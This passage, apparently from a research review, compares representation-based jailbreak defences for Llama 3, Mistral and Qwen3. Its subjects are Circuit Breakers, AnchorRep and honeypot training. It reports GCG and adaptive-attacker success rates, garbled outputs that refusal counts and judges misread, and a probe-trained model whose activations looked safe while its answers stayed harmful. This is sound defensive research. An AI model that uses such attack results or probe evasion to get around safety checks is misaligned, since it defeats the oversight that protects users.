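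The method is sensitive to its settings too. On Llama 3, when the loss was applied at layer 15 instead of layer 16, GCG prompts optimised on that model succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 5% for the undefended model. A small tuning mistake could therefore make a model less safe than having no defence.

### Garbled answers that refusal counts miss

The AnchorRep paper also retrained four older defences and tested them with the same 2,000 prompts. In the next table, "own-model prompts" are the 100 that the paper optimised on the same base model. These prompts seem to predate the defences, because they succeeded only 2% of the time against AnchorRep on Mistral, whereas new GCG prompts reached 40%. The rates for the undefended models come from automated judging alone.

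| Model and defence | ASR, own-model prompts | ASR, transferred prompts | Benign Garble Rate | Change in OR-Bench refusals | Change in MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 5% | 2.3% | 0% | – | – |
| Llama 3, Circuit Breakers | 0% | 0% | 77.1% | −48.6 | −0.18 |
| Llama 3, RMU | 4% | 1.0% | 0.1% | +0.1 | +0.01 |
| Llama 3, RepBend | 4% | 1.0% | 0.1% | +9.2 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3, triplet loss | 0% | 0.1% | 28.4% | −1.1 | −0.06 |
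| Llama 3, AnchorRep | 1% | 1.1% | 0% | −7.7 | +0.11 |
| Mistral, undefended | 77% | 34.5% | 0% | – | – |
| Mistral, Circuit Breakers | 2% | 1.0% | 22.1% | −2.4 | −0.01 |
| Mistral, RMU | 73% | 33.9% | 0.4% | +0.2 | −0.09 |
| Mistral, RepBend | 3% | 1.9% | 10.0% | +9.9 | −0.07 |
| Mistral, triplet loss | 5% | 1.8% | 33.6% | +17.6 | −2.36 |
| Mistral, AnchorRep | 2% | 1.0% | 0% | +4.1 | −0.05 |

The developers measured the Benign Garble Rate on harmless OR-Bench prompts with a small gibberish classifier and simple rules that flag text with too few common words or too much repetition.

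Refusal counts miss garbled answers because they usually rely on phrases such as "I cannot", which garbled text does not contain. Circuit Breakers cut Llama 3's measured refusal rate on the harmless prompts in OR-Bench from 66.0% to 17.4%, but 77.1% of the responses were garbled. If no response was counted as both garbled and a refusal, only 5.5% of the prompts received a coherent answer, compared with 34% before the defence.

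The MT-Bench score also did not reveal the problem, falling by only 0.18 points, because the benchmark's questions are not close to the forget set. The Benign Garble Rate measures how often harmless requests that sound dangerous get garbled answers, so a user with ordinary questions might never see one.

How often Circuit Breakers garbles such requests depends on how developers train it. AnchorRep's developers applied the loss at layers 18 to 30, while Zou and colleagues used layers 10 and 20. The choice of layers cannot fully explain the garbling, because the released Mistral model garbled 83.1% of the same prompts. But the Mistral model that Yousefpour and colleagues retrained complied with 97.6% of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it cannot have garbled many of them.

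The results for the other retrained models should also be read with caution. With RMU, Mistral's ASR for own-model prompts was 73%, close to the undefended 77%, and little else changed. The training, which used the settings Li and colleagues had chosen for Zephyr, seems to have had almost no effect, so the result is poor evidence about RMU itself.

The Mistral model retrained with the triplet loss scored 25.5% on MMLU, no better than guessing, whereas Simko and colleagues had found no drop in its score. The retraining had evidently damaged the model, so the 33.6% garble rate may not apply to the original. The Llama 3 result is a better reason to worry about how the triplet loss affects responses to harmless requests, because MMLU fell by only 2.7 points there.

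RepBend had little effect on garbling on Llama 3, but it raised refusals by 9.2 points. AnchorRep was the only method that kept the transfer attack success rate at or below 2%, caused no garbling and raised refusals by at most 8 points. Its developers chose those limits and had tuned AnchorRep far more than the other methods.

Automated judges can also misclassify garbled text as harmful. In a separate test, the WildGuard classifier marked 71 of 100 garbled outputs as harmful, compared with 15 for Llama Guard and 13 for HarmBench's standard classifier. Chu and colleagues used Llama Guard when they found that Circuit Breakers made Llama 3 less safe under GCG. Llama Guard's error rate on garbled text could explain part, but not all, of that result.

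### Why the released Circuit Breakers model scored so well on MT-Bench

In AnchorRep's tests, the released Llama 3 model with Circuit Breakers scored 7.20 on MT-Bench, the retrained version scored 6.24, and the undefended model scored 6.44. Safety training rarely improves general answers, so the researchers read the responses.

In 120 of 160 answers, the released model kept writing after it had finished, adding further turns of an imaginary conversation in which it often agreed with itself. The undefended and retrained models never did this. The released model's first-turn answers were also 58% longer on average. On one coding question, the undefended and released models gave identical code, but the judge, a local copy of Llama 3, gave the undefended model 5 and the released model 9. It seems to have scored the extra text as thoroughness.

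The researchers traced the behaviour to a software setting in the released model that replaces the end-of-turn marker with the end-of-text marker. They think this setting kept the model from learning where to stop, but they did not test this by retraining the model with the setting. Zou and colleagues had measured a slight fall on MT-Bench, so the inflated score may also depend on the judge and on how the model is run.

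### Honeypot training: making successful attacks less useful

Models trained with AnchorRep often gave fluent answers with no practical value when they failed to refuse. For example, when asked for a machine to read people's minds, one model advertised an imaginary gadget. AnchorRep's developers call this hollow compliance, and it was a side effect of their method. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained models to fail this way.

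Most defences treat all harmful answers as equally bad, although a vague or false answer is much less dangerous than working instructions. The researchers therefore had a model without safety training write honeypots, answers that stay on the harmful topic and look dangerous to an automated judge but would not work. One honeypot about malware includes the instruction to tap the Ctrl key three times.

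The training loss discourages both kinds of answer but discourages real harmful ones more:

L = L_harm + L_honeypot + w L_pref + L_retain + v KL

Let ℓ be an answer's average prediction loss per token, so a higher ℓ means a less probable answer. The terms specific to this method are

L_harm = mean max(0, τ − ℓ_harm)²

L_honeypot = mean max(0, τ − ℓ_honeypot)²

L_pref = −mean log σ(β(ℓ_harm − ℓ_honeypot − m))

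The first two formulas penalise the model until both kinds of answer are improbable enough, which at the default τ of 5 means a typical token probability of about 0.7%. The preference term makes the honeypot more probable than the real harmful answer. The retain term keeps ℓ close to its original value on harmless text.

Suppose ℓ is 6 for a harmful answer and 5 for a honeypot. Neither gets a penalty for being too probable. With β = 2 and m = 0.5, the preference loss is 0.31, and it would be 3.05 if the two values of ℓ were swapped. Over a 100-token answer, a difference of 1 per token makes the honeypot e¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the harmful answer.

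The preference term omits the reference model used in ordinary DPO. Honeypots are often nonsensical, so the original model gives them a much lower probability than real harmful answers. DPO would reward narrowing that gap even if the harmful answer remained more probable than the honeypot.

Simko and colleagues also added honeypots to Circuit Breakers, applying the RR forget term to both harmful answers and honeypots and including the preference and KL terms. They warn that a model could learn to satisfy the RR term by changing its harmful representations while harmful outputs stay likely. To reduce this risk, they directly limit the probability of both harmful answers and honeypots. They do not measure how often the problem occurs, but training against a fixed probe had already produced a similar result in another Llama 3 8B model, whose activations came to look safe while its answers stayed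 harmful.

### Honeypots and the limits of judges

The researchers tested each judge on 1,000 honeypots and 1,000 real harmful answers, and common judges could barely distinguish the two. For their actionability judge, they used GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a reasoning model they instructed to identify usable guidance and reject honeypots.

| Judge | Real harmful answers flagged | Honeypots flagged |
|---|---|---|
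| HarmBench | 96.2% | 90.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 93.9% | 84.3% |
| WildGuard | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| JailJudge | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| Actionability judge | 78.2% | 36.1% |

Six AI safety researchers from outside the team rated a sample of the answers from 0 to 4 for how actionable they were. Real harmful answers averaged 3.38 and honeypots 1.50. Souly and colleagues had found StrongREJECT close to human ratings on average, but they used answers that weren't written to mislead a judge. The strictest judge still found usable guidance in more than a third of the honeypots.

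### Results against an adaptive attacker

In the main test, a language model learned by reinforcement learning to write jailbreaks for the particular defended model. This attacker could also choose the opening words of the defended model's answer. The table gives the ASR on 205 requests. The combined score averages all the judges above except StrongREJECT, which guided the attacker.

| Defence | Llama 3 8B, combined | Llama 3 8B, actionable | Qwen3 8B, combined | Qwen3 8B, actionable |
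|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.9% | 66.3% | 77.3% | 60.0% |
| Probability limits only | 78.6% | 58.1% | 74.0% | 59.5% |
| Probability limits with honeypots | 59.9% | 32.2% | 53.0% | 39.0% |
| Circuit Breakers | 47.4% | 12.7% | 72.8% | 44.4% |
| Circuit Breakers with honeypots | 54.6% | 20.0% | 55.1% | 8.3% |

Honeypots helped in three of the four comparisons but made Circuit Breakers worse on Llama 3. Simko and colleagues chose the settings using embedding attacks, which favoured the strongest preference term, and did not adjust them for this attacker. In the embedding tests, honeypots lowered the combined score in all four cases.

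The combined score probably exaggerates the danger of the Circuit Breakers models. The Llama 3 version had an ASR of 98.0% under WildGuard, although only 12.7% of attacks produced an actionable answer. AnchorRep found that WildGuard often flags gibberish, which may explain the gap. Honeypots still raised the average score from the other three judges from 30.5% to 40.9%, so garbled text does not explain the setback on Llama 3.

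Human ratings supported the improvement on Qwen3. Adding honeypots to Circuit Breakers reduced the average actionability of the attacked model's answers from 1.95 to 0.84 out of 4. Refusals also rose from 25% to 57% of the rated answers, so the improvement came partly from the model refusing more often and not only from it giving less useful answers when it didn't refuse.

In embedding tests of the version with probability limits, the weakest preference for honeypots lowered the actionable ASR more than the strongest did. Without the preference, the HarmBench ASR was 58% and 58% of those successes were actionable, so the actionable ASR (the product of the two) was about 34%. The strongest preference raised the ASR to 66% but lowered the actionable share to 43%, for an actionable ASR of about 29%. The weakest preference gave about 25%.

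The type of honeypot also mattered on Llama 3. When the model was trained on the most obviously nonsensical honeypots, every successful HarmBench attack produced an actionable answer, compared with 47% when it was trained on the most realistic ones. Qwen3 showed no clear pattern. Nonsense may be too unlike a real harmful answer for the model to give it instead when an attack succeeds. But more realistic honeypots are more likely to contain something useful to an attacker, and the actionability judge flagged 76% of the most realistic set.

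Honeypots gave little protection against an attacker who optimised input vectors on a large set of usable harmful answers. This white-box attack directly targets the kind of content that honeypots are meant to replace. On 41 requests, adding honeypots raised the combined ASR from 77% to 92% for Circuit Breakers on Llama 3. It also raised the ASR on both models for the version with probability limits. Honeypots helped only Circuit Breakers on Qwen3, lowering the ASR from 77% to 53%.

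The effect on ordinary users is less clear. Adding honeypots lowered scores on standard ability tests by at most about 1.5 points, and truthfulness scores mostly rose slightly. Those tests do not focus on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If such a request triggered the defence, the user might get a confident but false answer, which is harder to recognise as a failure than a refusal or random characters.
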